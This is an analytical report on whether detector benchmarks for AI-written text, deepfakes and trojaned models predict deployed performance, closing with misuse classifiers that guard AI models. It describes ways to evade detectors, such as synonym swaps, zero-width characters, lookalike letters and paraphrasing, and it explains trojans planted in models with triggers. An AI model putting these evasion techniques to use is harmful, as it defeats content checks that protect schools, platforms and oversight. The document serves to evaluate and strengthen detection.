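where p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities. AI-written text tends to have a lower perplexity than human writing because language models favour likely words. Suppose four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives a perplexity of 2.2. If someone replaces the first word with a synonym whose probability is 0.005, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 7.1. A reader might not notice the difference. Real detectors average over hundreds of words, so a single synonym hardly matters, but replacing one word in five can.

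### RAID and its shared task

Both signals depend heavily on which model wrote the text and how its user ran it. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *RAID*, using more than six million texts by 11 language models across eight kinds of writing, from news to recipes. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they help explain why detectors fail on new models.

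Measured with the language model LLaMA 7B, the human texts in RAID had an average perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of 9.1, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT's texts and 14.0 for those of an open model called MPT. A detector that looks for predictable writing should therefore catch ChatGPT and struggle with MPT. Binoculars, one of the best detectors of this type, caught 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 45.2% of MPT's, at a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts. Detection also depended on how the model was set to choose words. Binoculars caught every GPT-4 news article when the model always chose its most likely next word, but only 0.1% of news articles by another model, Mistral, when that model picked words at random according to their probabilities and avoided words it had already used.

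Trained classifiers also did poorly on some kinds of text. RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews. The best of the 12 detectors overall, a commercial product called Originality, caught 85% of unaltered AI texts but only 9% after a *homoglyph attack*, which swaps some letters for lookalikes from other alphabets.

Detectors scored far higher in a 2025 contest on the same benchmark, to which nine teams submitted 23 detectors (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*). At a false positive rate of 5%, the two best teams, Leidos and Pangram, caught about 99.3% of unaltered AI texts and 97.7% when the test included the 11 kinds of alteration. The organisers used the human texts in the test to fit a separate threshold for each detector and each kind of writing. A school or website can't do that, because it doesn't know which of the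 texts it receives are human. A 5% false positive rate would also mean ten false accusations for every 200 honest essays.

The organisers deliberately told entrants all the language models, kinds of writing and alterations in advance, and gave them training examples of each. They were testing whether one detector could cope with a large but fixed set of conditions, and found that it could. The task still wasn't easy, since all entries and baseline detectors averaged only 69.5% on text without alterations.

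Dugan and colleagues defend this design by arguing that most text sent to a detector probably comes from a few popular models and a few kinds of writing. This argument is reasonable for a company that retrains its detector whenever those models change, but it has little bearing on a detector that isn't retrained. The researchers also warn that success on known models does not imply success on unseen ones.

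Detectors may have benefited a little from shortcuts, such as the numbered steps that appeared in RAID's AI-written recipes but not in the human ones. When the organisers removed the most obvious differences of this kind and trained a new detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. The full effect could be larger, because they removed only the worst examples.

### RAID's leaders on other collections

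Dugan, Hwang and colleagues predicted that developers would specialise in their RAID benchmark even if they never trained on it. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) partly tested this prediction in *DeBERTa-ConPara*. They took every detector on the RAID leaderboard that had a public version and ran it on three other sets of texts, with a threshold chosen beforehand on separate validation data.

They report recall for RAID and balanced accuracy for the other sets, but the RAID recall can be converted to balanced accuracy. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detector correctly labels 95% of human texts as human, so its balanced accuracy on RAID is the average of its recall and 95%.

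| Detector | Recall on RAID | Balanced accuracy on RAID (calculated) | Average balanced accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 99.8% | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| ADAL | 96.3% | 95.6% | 55.3% |
| TMR | 95.8% | 95.4% | 70.6% |
| ModernBERT | 94.1% | 94.6% | 80.5% |
| Desklib | 91.2% | 93.1% | 79.2% |
| e5-small-lora | 85.7% | 90.3% | 71.3% |
| BERT-tiny | 84.2% | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| SuperAnnotate | 64.9% | 79.9% | 71.8% |
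| RADAR | 63.9% | 79.5% | 54.3% |

ADAL ranked second on RAID but did little better elsewhere than guessing, which would give 50%. MELD was the best on both measures. The rank correlation between the RAID scores and the scores elsewhere is 0.42, so the leaderboard would have given a buyer only limited help in choosing a detector.

The drop has at least two causes. RAID's thresholds suited its texts, while the single threshold used elsewhere may have been a poor fit for some detectors. The texts also differed in difficulty. Every detector in the table scored between 45% and 67% on one of the three sets, which consists of translations, summaries and paraphrases. SuperAnnotate scored 99% on a set of question-and-answer texts, despite its poor result on RAID.

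Mady and colleagues' own detector had a recall of 99.0% on RAID and averaged 93.1% on the other sets. But they acknowledge that they trained it on other portions of those same sets, so the results support using broad training data but don't show that the detector works on unseen sources. At a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%, it still caught 96.6% of the AI texts in RAID, though this too was familiar material.

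They then retrained the detector with about six times as much RAID data. At the 1% threshold, its recall rose by about half a point on RAID but fell by 3.4 points on MAGE, one of the other sets. The benchmark's creators had feared this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. Each figure comes from one training run, and the RAID measure varied by almost 11 points across three runs of a single configuration that differed only in their random seed.

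### The PAN contests

PAN, a long-running series of contests in text forensics, comes closer to testing detectors on unfamiliar text. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition. The texts were mainly essays, news articles and nineteenth-century fiction, along with versions of them generated by 14 language models. The organisers kept texts by OpenAI's o1 models out of the training data, used methods of disguise that entrants had not seen, and invited teams from a partner contest, ELOQUENT, to produce AI texts that would fool the detectors.

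The winning detector, by a team led by Macko, averaged 0.989 over five metrics. It missed 1.8% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of human ones. The runner-up scored 0.929. The o1 texts were no harder to detect than the rest, which surprised the organisers because o1 had been much harder in their earlier work. They suggest that the training data may have included texts from a similar model, or that 300 texts were too few to show a difference.

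The detectors had more trouble with disguised text than with text from a new model. The winning detector missed 42% of the texts rewritten by a paraphrasing program called DIPPER, although the rewriting often turned them into near-nonsense. When a language model was asked to write like a seven-year-old, many of the other detectors missed its text, but the winner did not. Macko's team had trained its detector partly on texts with swapped letters and had chosen the final version by its performance on samples from 18 other detection datasets.

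Detectors wrongly flagged an average of 15% of the 22 human texts that ELOQUENT supplied from new sources. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute this entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 could account for at most 9%, so some detectors must have flagged others. The 15% is a rough figure because there were so few texts.

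#### A year later

PAN's organisers reran the 2025 winner as a baseline in 2026. *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) had told entrants to expect surprises, such as new models and unknown methods of disguising AI text, but in the same domain. Thorat (2026) reports in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* that the old detector's mean score fell from 0.989 to 0.968 and that only two new entries beat it. Its AUC was 0.995 in both years. This is one of the clearest cases of a contest winner keeping its performance, at least within a familiar domain.

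A mean of 0.968 is less impressive than it sounds, because a baseline that used no information about the texts scored 0.728. A program that labeled every text AI-written would get the same separate scores as this baseline if about 75% of the texts were AI-written.

Entrants could also run their new detectors on the 2025 test, which gives a rough comparison of the two years.

| Detector | AUC, 2025 test | AUC, 2026 test | Mean score, 2025 test | Mean score, 2026 test |
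|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| Thorat's ModernBERT, recalibrated | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Thorat's ModernBERT | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.924 | 0.960 |
| Thorat's DeBERTa | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.882 |

The two ModernBERT versions did better on the newer test, so that test was not simply harder. Condrey's entry scored 0.979 on the 2025 test and had an AUC of 0.891 on the 2026 one. Condrey had chosen features that should work across different kinds of writing, such as how often words recur, but that didn't prevent the loss. Only the first row tests how a detector ages, because the detectors in the other rows were built after the 2025 contest.

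Like Hive's image detector, DeBERTa had a threshold that was badly placed for the new material. Its AUC hardly changed, but its accuracy at the fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.965 to 0.797. Thorat doesn't give the error rates, but the other metrics imply that it missed about 27% of the AI texts and flagged almost no human ones.

Thorat's other tests suggest that model size and broad training help detectors on unfamiliar text. He trained very small classifiers on one dataset at a time and tested each on four others. One had an AUC of 0.98 on its own dataset and 0.64 on another. The much larger ModernBERT detector, trained on three datasets together, had AUCs between 0.86 and 1.00 on nine collections left out of its training data. Because the detectors differ in both size and training data, we can't tell how much each contributed.

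### Altering the human texts too

Tests of evasion usually alter only the AI texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers, copy it from web pages with odd formatting, or ask a program to rephrase it. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same 11 alterations to both human and AI texts. They tested nine publicly available detectors on 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from RAID, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

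The worst result came from inserting zero-width spaces into human texts. These are invisible on the page but change the detector's input. The simplest detector, which averages the logarithm of each word's probability, flagged 98% of the altered texts, and Binoculars flagged 62%. On a second collection, two detectors flagged every altered human text.

Conventional tests, which alter only the AI texts, can make a detector seem more accurate when the alteration actually makes it less accurate. Adding zero-width spaces to only the AI texts raised the simplest detector's AUC from 0.752 on clean texts to 0.996, because the detector was picking up the spaces. When the human texts had the spaces too, its AUC fell to 0.576. Across the nine detectors and 11 alterations, altering only the AI texts raised AUC in 22 of 99 combinations, and altering the human texts too eliminated the improvement in all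 22.

#### When AUC rises and detection falls

Paraphrasing the AI texts with DIPPER raised the AUC of Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935, but the share of AI texts it caught at the 1% threshold fell from 74% to 68%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while recall is measured here at only one.

| | Scores | AUC | AI texts caught |
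|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | – | – |
| AI texts, original | 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| AI texts, paraphrased | 6, 6, 6, 9, 9 | 0.88 | 2 of 5 |

Paraphrasing raises the scores of the two lowest-scoring AI texts above those of most human texts, which greatly improves AUC. Both still score below the threshold, so the detector misses them, and another AI text that had been above the threshold drops below it. Shill and Nandi found a similar effect on real texts, where paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more alike. AUC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer AI texts.

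#### How worrying is the 98%?

The 98% false positive rate is the worst of 99 combinations, and it is easy to prevent. Removing zero-width characters before scoring brought the same detector's rate back to 1%. In 87 of the 99 combinations, detectors flagged 3% or less of the altered human texts. The other 12 all involved zero-width spaces, lookalike letters or paraphrasing. Few honest writers would put an invisible character after every second letter, and a human text that a language model has paraphrased is arguably no longer purely human. The study also left out commercial detectors, some of which clean up their input. Pangram's entry in the RAID contest cleaned up its input and caught 99.3% of AI texts with zero-width spaces.

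Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the recall of the detector Binoculars from 74% to 30%, and no cleaning step can reverse the substitutions. They barely raised false positives, so they help people evade detection without producing the false accusations that might alert an operator. Trained classifiers were less affected, but they had caught fewer than a quarter of the AI texts even before the words were replaced.

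Short texts can also cause false positives. When Shill and Nandi cut the texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of the human-written ones at a threshold meant to flag 1%, though Binoculars stayed stable. Exam answers and online comments are often that short, so honest writers are much more likely to be affected by this failure than by one caused by invisible characters.

### Products and outside audits

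OpenAI released a free classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 and took it down that July, citing its low accuracy. This is the best-known withdrawal of a detector, but it is not an example of a high test score falling in use. OpenAI had already said the classifier was weak, and its own test had found that it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

The accuracy advertised for Workado's AI-text detector seems not to have carried over to general writing. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Workado had advertised the detector as 98% accurate, although independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose writing. According to the commission, the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively, while telling customers that it had used a wider range of material. The two percentages may come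 from different mixes of human and AI texts, but 53% would be a poor result on any plausible mix for a product advertised as 98% accurate.

Other commercial detectors have done much better in independent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source detector on several kinds of writing, varying the length and the AI model. All three commercial products beat the open-source one. Pangram had false positive and false negative rates near zero, and it stayed accurate on very short passages and on texts altered by "humanizer" tools, which rewrite AI text to avoid detection. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy.

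Pangram had also tied for first place in the RAID contest with altered texts included, so at least one contest leader did well on material chosen by someone else, at a limit ten times stricter than the contest's. However, companies update their detectors, so the audited version may not be the one that won, and good results on text from the AI models of 2025 don't guarantee good results on text from later ones. Pangram's advantage may come as much from frequent retraining as from the quality of any one version.

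Even the best of these results mostly concern texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. PAN's 2025 contest had a second task for texts that people and AI had produced together, with six categories such as human writing polished by a machine and AI writing edited by a person. The best of 21 entries had an F1 of 0.65, against 0.48 for the best baseline. Choosing among six categories is harder than choosing between two, so this score isn't comparable with those above. A student who asks a language model to correct an essay produces this kind of text, and whether a detector should flag it depends on the school's rules as well as on how it was written.

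## Which test designs predict performance after release?

A test predicts performance after release only as far as it reproduces the conditions of use, and no single design reproduces all of them. The best evidence would come from scoring the same detectors under several designs and then measuring their performance after release. Organisers rarely do this, so most of the evidence for a design is indirect. It consists of cases where the design revealed a drop in performance that an ordinary test would have missed.

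| Design choice | Cause of the gap it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few submissions | Tuning to the leaderboard | One faulty upload can ruin a good entry |
| Code submission | Tuning, and labelling the test items by hand | The organiser pays for computing, and companies must hand over their software |
| Hidden data from a new source | Shortcuts and unfamiliar material | More collecting and labelling, and a drop that is harder to explain |
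| Threshold fixed in advance | Badly placed thresholds | A good detector can fail because of a setting that is easy to correct |
| Random sample of real traffic | Rare targets and untypical innocent items | Many labels for very few targets |
| Tests on later data | Change over time | Waiting for new items and for reliable labels |
| Attack team with a stated budget | Opponents who adapt | Skilled labour, for a result that holds only for that budget |
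| Regular renewal of test items | Years of tuning to one test, and outdated items | Scores from different rounds are hard to compare |

### Sealed tests and the TrojAI programme

Limiting feedback is easy, but it usually removes only a small part of the gap between competition scores and deployed performance, since ordinary tuning tends to add about a point or less to a score. An entrant who may submit only once has no earlier score to learn from, so the organiser does not need a protective algorithm such as the Ladder. Code submission is a stronger safeguard because entrants never see the test items.

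The US programme TrojAI had teams submit code and limited how often they could do so. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started the programme to find *trojans*, hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI model and can later set off with a trigger. For example, a classifier with a trojan might read traffic signs correctly until a red polygon appears on one. Each test item was a trained model, and a detector had to estimate the probability that the model contained a trojan.

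*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the organisers tested teams' programs. The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They divided most collections of models into a public training set, a withheld test set and a second withheld set called the holdout. Teams uploaded programs, which the organisers' servers ran on the test models, and a timer limited how soon each team could submit again. Teams could use a separate server to fix programs that crashed.

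After a round on image classifiers in February 2021, the organisers compared detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout sets. Several detectors did better on the training models than on the withheld ones. One team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both withheld sets. Its fifth did somewhat worse on the training models but better on the withheld sets. Scores on the test set were not significantly better than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had learned about the test models from repeated submissions. Reese and colleagues base this on graphs for three teams in one round, which could easily miss a small effect.

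Detectors from three successive image-classification rounds were tested on models from the other rounds. Many did poorly, even though the task and the organisers were the same. Entries from the team ARM-UCSD did well in their own round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. As the programme went on, one team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, produced detectors that worked on more of the other rounds. For most other teams, a good score on a well-protected test was a poor predictor of performance even on the same organisers' next test.

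Sealing a test set also helps little if the set is tiny. One TrojAI round on language models had only 12 test models and no holdout. If half of those models were clean and a detector flagged none of the six, its false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 39%.

### The NTIRE 2026 deepfake challenge

The NTIRE 2026 Robust Deepfake Detection Challenge used three of the designs in the table: it limited submissions, checked the leaders' code and added new material at each stage. NTIRE is an annual image-processing workshop that runs many contests. In this one, entrants had to recognise altered faces in images that the organisers had deliberately damaged, for example with noise or heavy compression. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) reports 337 participants and 57 submissions on the final leaderboard.

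| Split | Images | Methods of faking | Damage to the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | FaceSwap | Noise, blur, compression, resizing, changes of colour and contrast |
| Validation | 100 | The same, plus StyleFeatureEditor | The same, plus two more kinds of noise |
| Public test | 1,000 | The same, plus FSGAN | Common kinds at new strengths, plus salt-and-pepper noise, black-and-white filters and overlays |
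| Private test | 1,000 | The same, plus one more | The same, plus two more uncommon kinds |

Entrants could train on any other public data. During development they could check their detectors on the validation images through a server that kept the labels hidden. The organisers released the 1,000 public test images 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per team. That left little time to label the images by hand and train on them, but Hopf and colleagues acknowledge that a team could have done it. They therefore ran the seven leading teams' code themselves on the private test, which no entrant had seen, and ranked those teams by their private scores.

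| Final rank | Team | AUC, public test | AUC, private test | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.9218 | 0.9168 | 0.005 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.8901 | 0.8824 | 0.008 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.9234 | 0.8691 | 0.054 |
| 4 | HCMUS-Aqua | 0.8775 | 0.8523 | 0.025 |
| 5 | acvlab | 0.8461 | 0.8007 | 0.045 |
| 6 | Reagvis Lab | 0.8430 | 0.7934 | 0.050 |
| 7 | Hit Virlab | 0.8418 | 0.7620 | 0.080 |

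With 500 fakes and 500 genuine images, an AUC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.01. The winner's fall of 0.005 is therefore no larger than chance would produce, but the falls of AntInternational and Hit Virlab are several times larger than chance would explain. AntInternational's lead of 0.0016 over ShallowReal on the public test was effectively a tie. It trailed ShallowReal by almost 0.05 on the private test, which revealed a real difference that the public test did not show.

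Hopf and colleagues saw no major changes in rank and so do not suspect that anyone trained on the public test. I agree, but the stable ranking is weak support, because the order would also have held if every team had tuned to that test equally. The single submission and the short deadline are better reasons to believe it. If these limits worked, the larger falls in score came mostly from the new faking method and the new kinds of damage. Separate scores for the familiar and unfamiliar parts of the private test would show whether they did.

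The 100 validation images gave a rougher estimate of test performance. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (Le-Phan, Le and colleagues, 2026), the fourth-placed team's paper, reports that one model's AUC was 0.9303 on the validation set and 0.8713 on the public test. With only 100 images, a 95% interval around the validation score extends about 0.05 on each side, so chance may explain much of the drop. The small set was still useful for choosing between versions. Adding recent high-quality fakes to the training data raised the team's AUC by 0.020 on the validation images and 0.017 on the public test.

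#### What the winner's small gap leaves open

The winner's nearly unchanged score shows that its detector could handle one more faking method and two more kinds of damage. But every image in all four splits came from CelebV-HQ, a collection of celebrity face videos, so the score doesn't show whether the detector would work on images from another source. A detector could score well on all four splits by relying on a shortcut that depends on how CelebV-HQ's creators chose and cropped their videos. The contest also left out faces generated from scratch.

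Half the images in each split were fake, and the only metric was AUC. Hopf and colleagues chose AUC because it avoids problems with calibration on unfamiliar test sets, but an operator has to deal with those problems. If the scores of fake and genuine images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.9168 would catch about 36% of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. If one image in a thousand were fake, about 3% of the images it flagged would be fake. According to Le-Phan and colleagues, the rules also required entrants to round every score to the nearest 0.1, which leaves eleven possible scores, too few for setting a strict threshold.

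#### A wider range of sources

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister contest on wholly AI-generated images. Its dataset was far more varied, with 42 image generators, 36 kinds of distortion and genuine images from three large web collections. The organisers kept most of the best generators out of the training data and used more of them in each later split. They also matched the generated images to the genuine ones in subject, size and JPEG quality, so that detectors could not rely on differences in compression, a shortcut that spoiled some earlier contests.

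The organisers reran the submitted models to verify the scores. Seven of the nine leading teams had a higher AUC on distorted images in the hidden test than in the open test, and the top two teams' AUC fell by 0.003 or less. This is good evidence that the teams did not tune their models to the open test, unless the hidden images were easier, which the organisers did not intend.

Withholding labels does not hide the test conditions. TeleAI-TeleGuard, which finished third, looked at the validation images and added three kinds of distortion to its training data to match them. Nothing suggests that this broke the rules, but an operator cannot inspect future traffic in the same way. Only code submission prevents teams from inspecting the images.

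ShallowReal, which won the contest on damaged faces, came ninth in this one. Its average AUC was 0.995 on clean images but 0.834 on distorted ones, where the winner, MICV, had 0.972. The tasks differ and the team may have entered different programs, but a buyer looking for a "robust" image detector would have drawn opposite conclusions about this team from two contests at the same workshop.

### Thresholds and random traffic

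Fixing the threshold in advance tests whether a detector works at that threshold, which AUC does not measure. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a text detector that had an AUC of 0.89 on one task but caught less than 20% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%. The paper recommends recall at a stated false positive rate as the standard measure. The TrojAI organisers moved from log loss to AUC partly because log loss had encouraged teams to give cautious answers near 0.5, but AUC does not measure whether a team can set a usable threshold.

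Even recall at a 1% false positive rate usually overstates deployed performance, because researchers set the threshold after seeing which test items are genuine. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) also reports results at a threshold set beforehand. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind and were testing its detector, so they had an interest in good results, but some were unflattering. On the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that people had encountered online, the detector had an AUC of 0.822. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch 24% of the fakes. At its preset threshold of 0.5, it caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine clips.

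The preset threshold can also be too strict. On images partly repainted by the program LaMa, the same company's image detector had an AUC of 0.980 but caught only 41% of the fakes at the preset threshold of 0.5. A good test therefore reports both the AUC, which shows what the detector could do, and the result at the preset threshold, which shows what a buyer would get on the first day.

Neither figure measures performance at the true base rate among ordinary innocent items. A random sample of real traffic does, as HateDay's random tweets did for hate speech. This approach takes a lot of labeling because most of the sampled items are innocent. Measuring only false positives takes much less, as the test plan below explains.

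### Later data and renewed tests

Malware research strongly supports testing on later data. TESSERACT found that random splits had inflated scores and that splitting by date lowered them. For a product, the cleanest version of this test is to freeze the detector and run it on data created afterward. Miyachi and Uys froze detectors at their 15 April 2026 versions and, more than two months later, ran them on 16,068 images and 17,039 videos that competition participants had generated since that date. At the preset threshold, the detectors caught 92.3% of the images and 80.0% of the videos.

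BitMind froze the detectors before any test item existed, so no item could have leaked into the training data. But every item was fake, so the test could not measure false positives. The items also came from the competition that supplies BitMind's training data. Recall barely changed over the three weeks they covered, but that is too short a period to reveal a slow decline.

Miyachi and Uys also compared successive versions on one fixed test set. Between the November 2025 and April 2026 versions, the AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for videos. Unlike the first version, the later ones had trained on other output from the generators in the test. The gains are therefore evidence of how much retraining helps once a new generator is known, not that the later versions would handle the next unknown generator any better. Buyers should still ask which version a published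 score belongs to, since the AUC rose by 0.06 to 0.07 in five months.

Renewing the test items keeps a benchmark current, but scores from different years can then no longer be compared directly, because a lower score may mean a worse detector or a harder test. Running old detectors on the new items mostly solves this problem. TrojAI did this across its rounds, and the PAN text contest did it in 2026 by entering the 2025 winner as a baseline.

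### Detectors against generators

In the GenAI evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency, some teams write programs that generate text, and opposing teams build detectors to tell that text from human writing. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, in which both people and AI models summarised sets of about 25 news articles in at most 250 words. Six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part.

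NIST tested the detectors on three sets of summaries. The first had 104, and NIST generated all the AI-written ones itself with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On this set, the best detector had an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4. The second set had 530 summaries and the third had 1,683, and both included summaries from the generator teams. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, but the later rounds still show the effect of adding an attack team to the test.

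In the third round, detector submission 397 had an AUC of 0.9972 against seven of the generator submissions and 0.4972 against four others, two of which came from the same team as the seven. Both values fit a detector that answered only yes or no and wrongly flagged one of the 180 human summaries. Such a detector would have an AUC of 1 − 0.5/180 = 0.9972 against a generator if it flagged all of that generator's summaries, and 0.5 × 179/180 = 0.4972 if it flagged none. Submission 397 therefore seems to have caught everything from seven generators and nothing from four, with the same human texts and the same threshold. An average over the eleven would not describe its performance against any of them.

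Another detector had an AUC of 0.008 against one generator, so it almost always rated AI summaries as more human than human-written ones. Iyer and colleagues also found detectors with a high AUC whose scores were unreliable as probabilities, and they warn that a threshold of 0.5 would cause many false positives with these detectors.

Detectors reportedly improved over the three rounds, but two other factors may explain some of the improvement. The number of outside detector teams fell from eleven to six, and weaker teams may have been more likely to leave. The second test also contained all of the first, and the third reused 270 AI summaries from the second.

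A detector's result against attackers also depends heavily on how much they can change each colour value in an image. Miyachi and Uys tested their image detector at three limits on that change, using altered images published by Eddoubi and colleagues.

| Largest permitted change | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.969 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.894 | 44% |
| 16 | 0.821 | 26% |
| 32 | 0.695 | 11% |

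The makers of these images designed them to fool other detectors, so an attacker who could query BitMind's detector would probably reduce its performance more at every limit.

NIST plans to expand its programme beyond text. It has scheduled a new text challenge and an image watermark challenge for October 2026, with image and audio challenges to follow.

The UK government is organising its tests around particular harms. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes benchmark tests and a scenario-based live event in January 2026. Microsoft hosted the four-day event, which had more than 350 participants, including Interpol, according to The Paypers' *UK government develops deepfake detection evaluation framework*. The government then announced a framework for testing detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. Biometric Update's *New UK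 deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that the framework was still to be developed, so the announcement is not evidence that scenario tests predict performance better. Separate results for each threat would at least help buyers, since a bank that checks faces on video calls and a website that removes sexual images receive very different material.

### A test plan for one detector

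Suppose a video site receives a million uploads a month, of which perhaps one in a thousand is a deepfake. Its detector sends suspicious clips to human reviewers, who can handle about 1,000 false alarms a month, so its false positive rate can be at most about 0.1%.

The site starts by freezing one version of the detector. It sets the threshold on one random sample of uploads and tests the detector on another, because a threshold chosen on the test sample would make the false positive rate look too low. Before the test, it writes down what result would count as a pass.

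#### Innocent clips

If a detector's false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms on n independent innocent clips is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1%, this chance falls below 5% when n reaches 2,995. Zero false alarms on about 3,000 innocent clips gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the false positive rate. In general, the bound after zero false alarms on n clips is about 3/n.

However, a test with only 3,000 clips would reject many good detectors. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would raise at least one false alarm in 78% of such tests and so fail. The site can allow some false alarms if it tests more clips.

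| False alarms allowed | Innocent clips needed | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The site chooses a sample of 17,000 clips. Reviewers need to examine only the clips that the detector flags, because an unflagged clip can't be a false alarm and the 17 or so deepfakes in the sample hardly change the number of real clips. The site should take at most one clip from each account, since clips from the same person's camera are not independent tests.

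#### Fakes

Seventeen deepfakes are far too few to measure recall, so the site collects fakes separately:

- 300 deepfakes that users reported in the past three months and reviewers confirmed.
- 300 that the site makes with face-swapping programs released after the detector's training ended, using clips from ordinary uploads.
- 300 from an attack team of two people, who have a week and 1,000 queries. They see only whether the detector flags a clip, and viewers must still find the altered clips convincing.

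With 300 fakes and a recall of 70%, the 95% confidence interval extends about five percentage points on each side. The site reports the three recalls separately, at the threshold it has already fixed, because an average would depend on an arbitrary mix. Recall on the reported fakes is probably an overestimate, because these are the fakes that somebody noticed.

#### Auditing unflagged clips after release

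Suppose a detector screens 1,000,000 clips in the first month and flags 1,200, of which reviewers confirm 700 as fake. Its precision is 58%, but we still don't know how many fakes it missed among the other 998,800 clips. A random sample of 6,000 of those might contain only one fake, which would make any estimate of the number missed very unstable.

Sampling more heavily where misses are likely works better. The site takes the 20,000 unflagged clips with the highest scores, which are near misses, and has reviewers check 2,000 of them at random. They also check 4,000 of the remaining 978,800. The estimate weights each find by the number of clips it represents:

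missed fakes ≈ sum over groups of (clips in group / clips checked) × fakes found

If reviewers find 20 fakes among the near misses and none in the other group, the estimate is 10 × 20 = 200 missed fakes. Recall would then be 700 out of 900, or 78%.

Reviewers found no fakes in 4,000 clips from the larger group, but the upper bound on the share of fakes there is still about 0.075%, which allows for 733 more missed fakes. Recall could then be as low as 43%, before counting the uncertainty in the 200. To lower the bound to 100 missed fakes, reviewers would have to check about 29,300 clips from the larger group.

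The site can reduce this work by finding likely misses in ways that don't depend on the detector's score. It could form a third group from clips that the detector didn't flag but that users reported or a different detector flagged, and check a larger share of those. The formula stays the same as long as the groups don't overlap and the site samples each at random. Repeating the audit every month would show whether recall was declining, and the site could add the fakes it found to the next test set before anyone used them for retraining.

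Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the largest group, where each fake found represents about 245 clips. Wrongly labelling four genuine clips there as fake would add nearly 1,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check every clip labelled as fake without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

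## What does this imply for safety tests of AI models?

AI developers test *misuse classifiers*, programs that monitor people's conversations with an AI model and block requests for help with, say, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. These classifiers are detectors, so the findings from detection contests on new sources, rare targets and adapting opponents apply to them directly. Developers also test the model's own behaviour, such as whether it cheats or sabotages work when it has the chance, but the findings apply to those tests only by analogy.

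### Misuse classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with *constitutional classifiers*, which it trains on artificial conversations using written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successors. Together, the two papers report false alarm rates on very different material.

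| Classifiers | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | Real traffic | 0.38% |
| First generation | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
| First generation | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder benchmark | 26% |
| 2026 production system | Real traffic | 0.05% |

The first generation of classifiers had a far higher false alarm rate on the exam questions than in ordinary use, because few users ask about advanced chemistry. But a research chemist would have seen a rate closer to the one on the exam questions, which an average over all traffic hides. Larger classifiers raised fewer false alarms on these questions and resisted attacks equally well.

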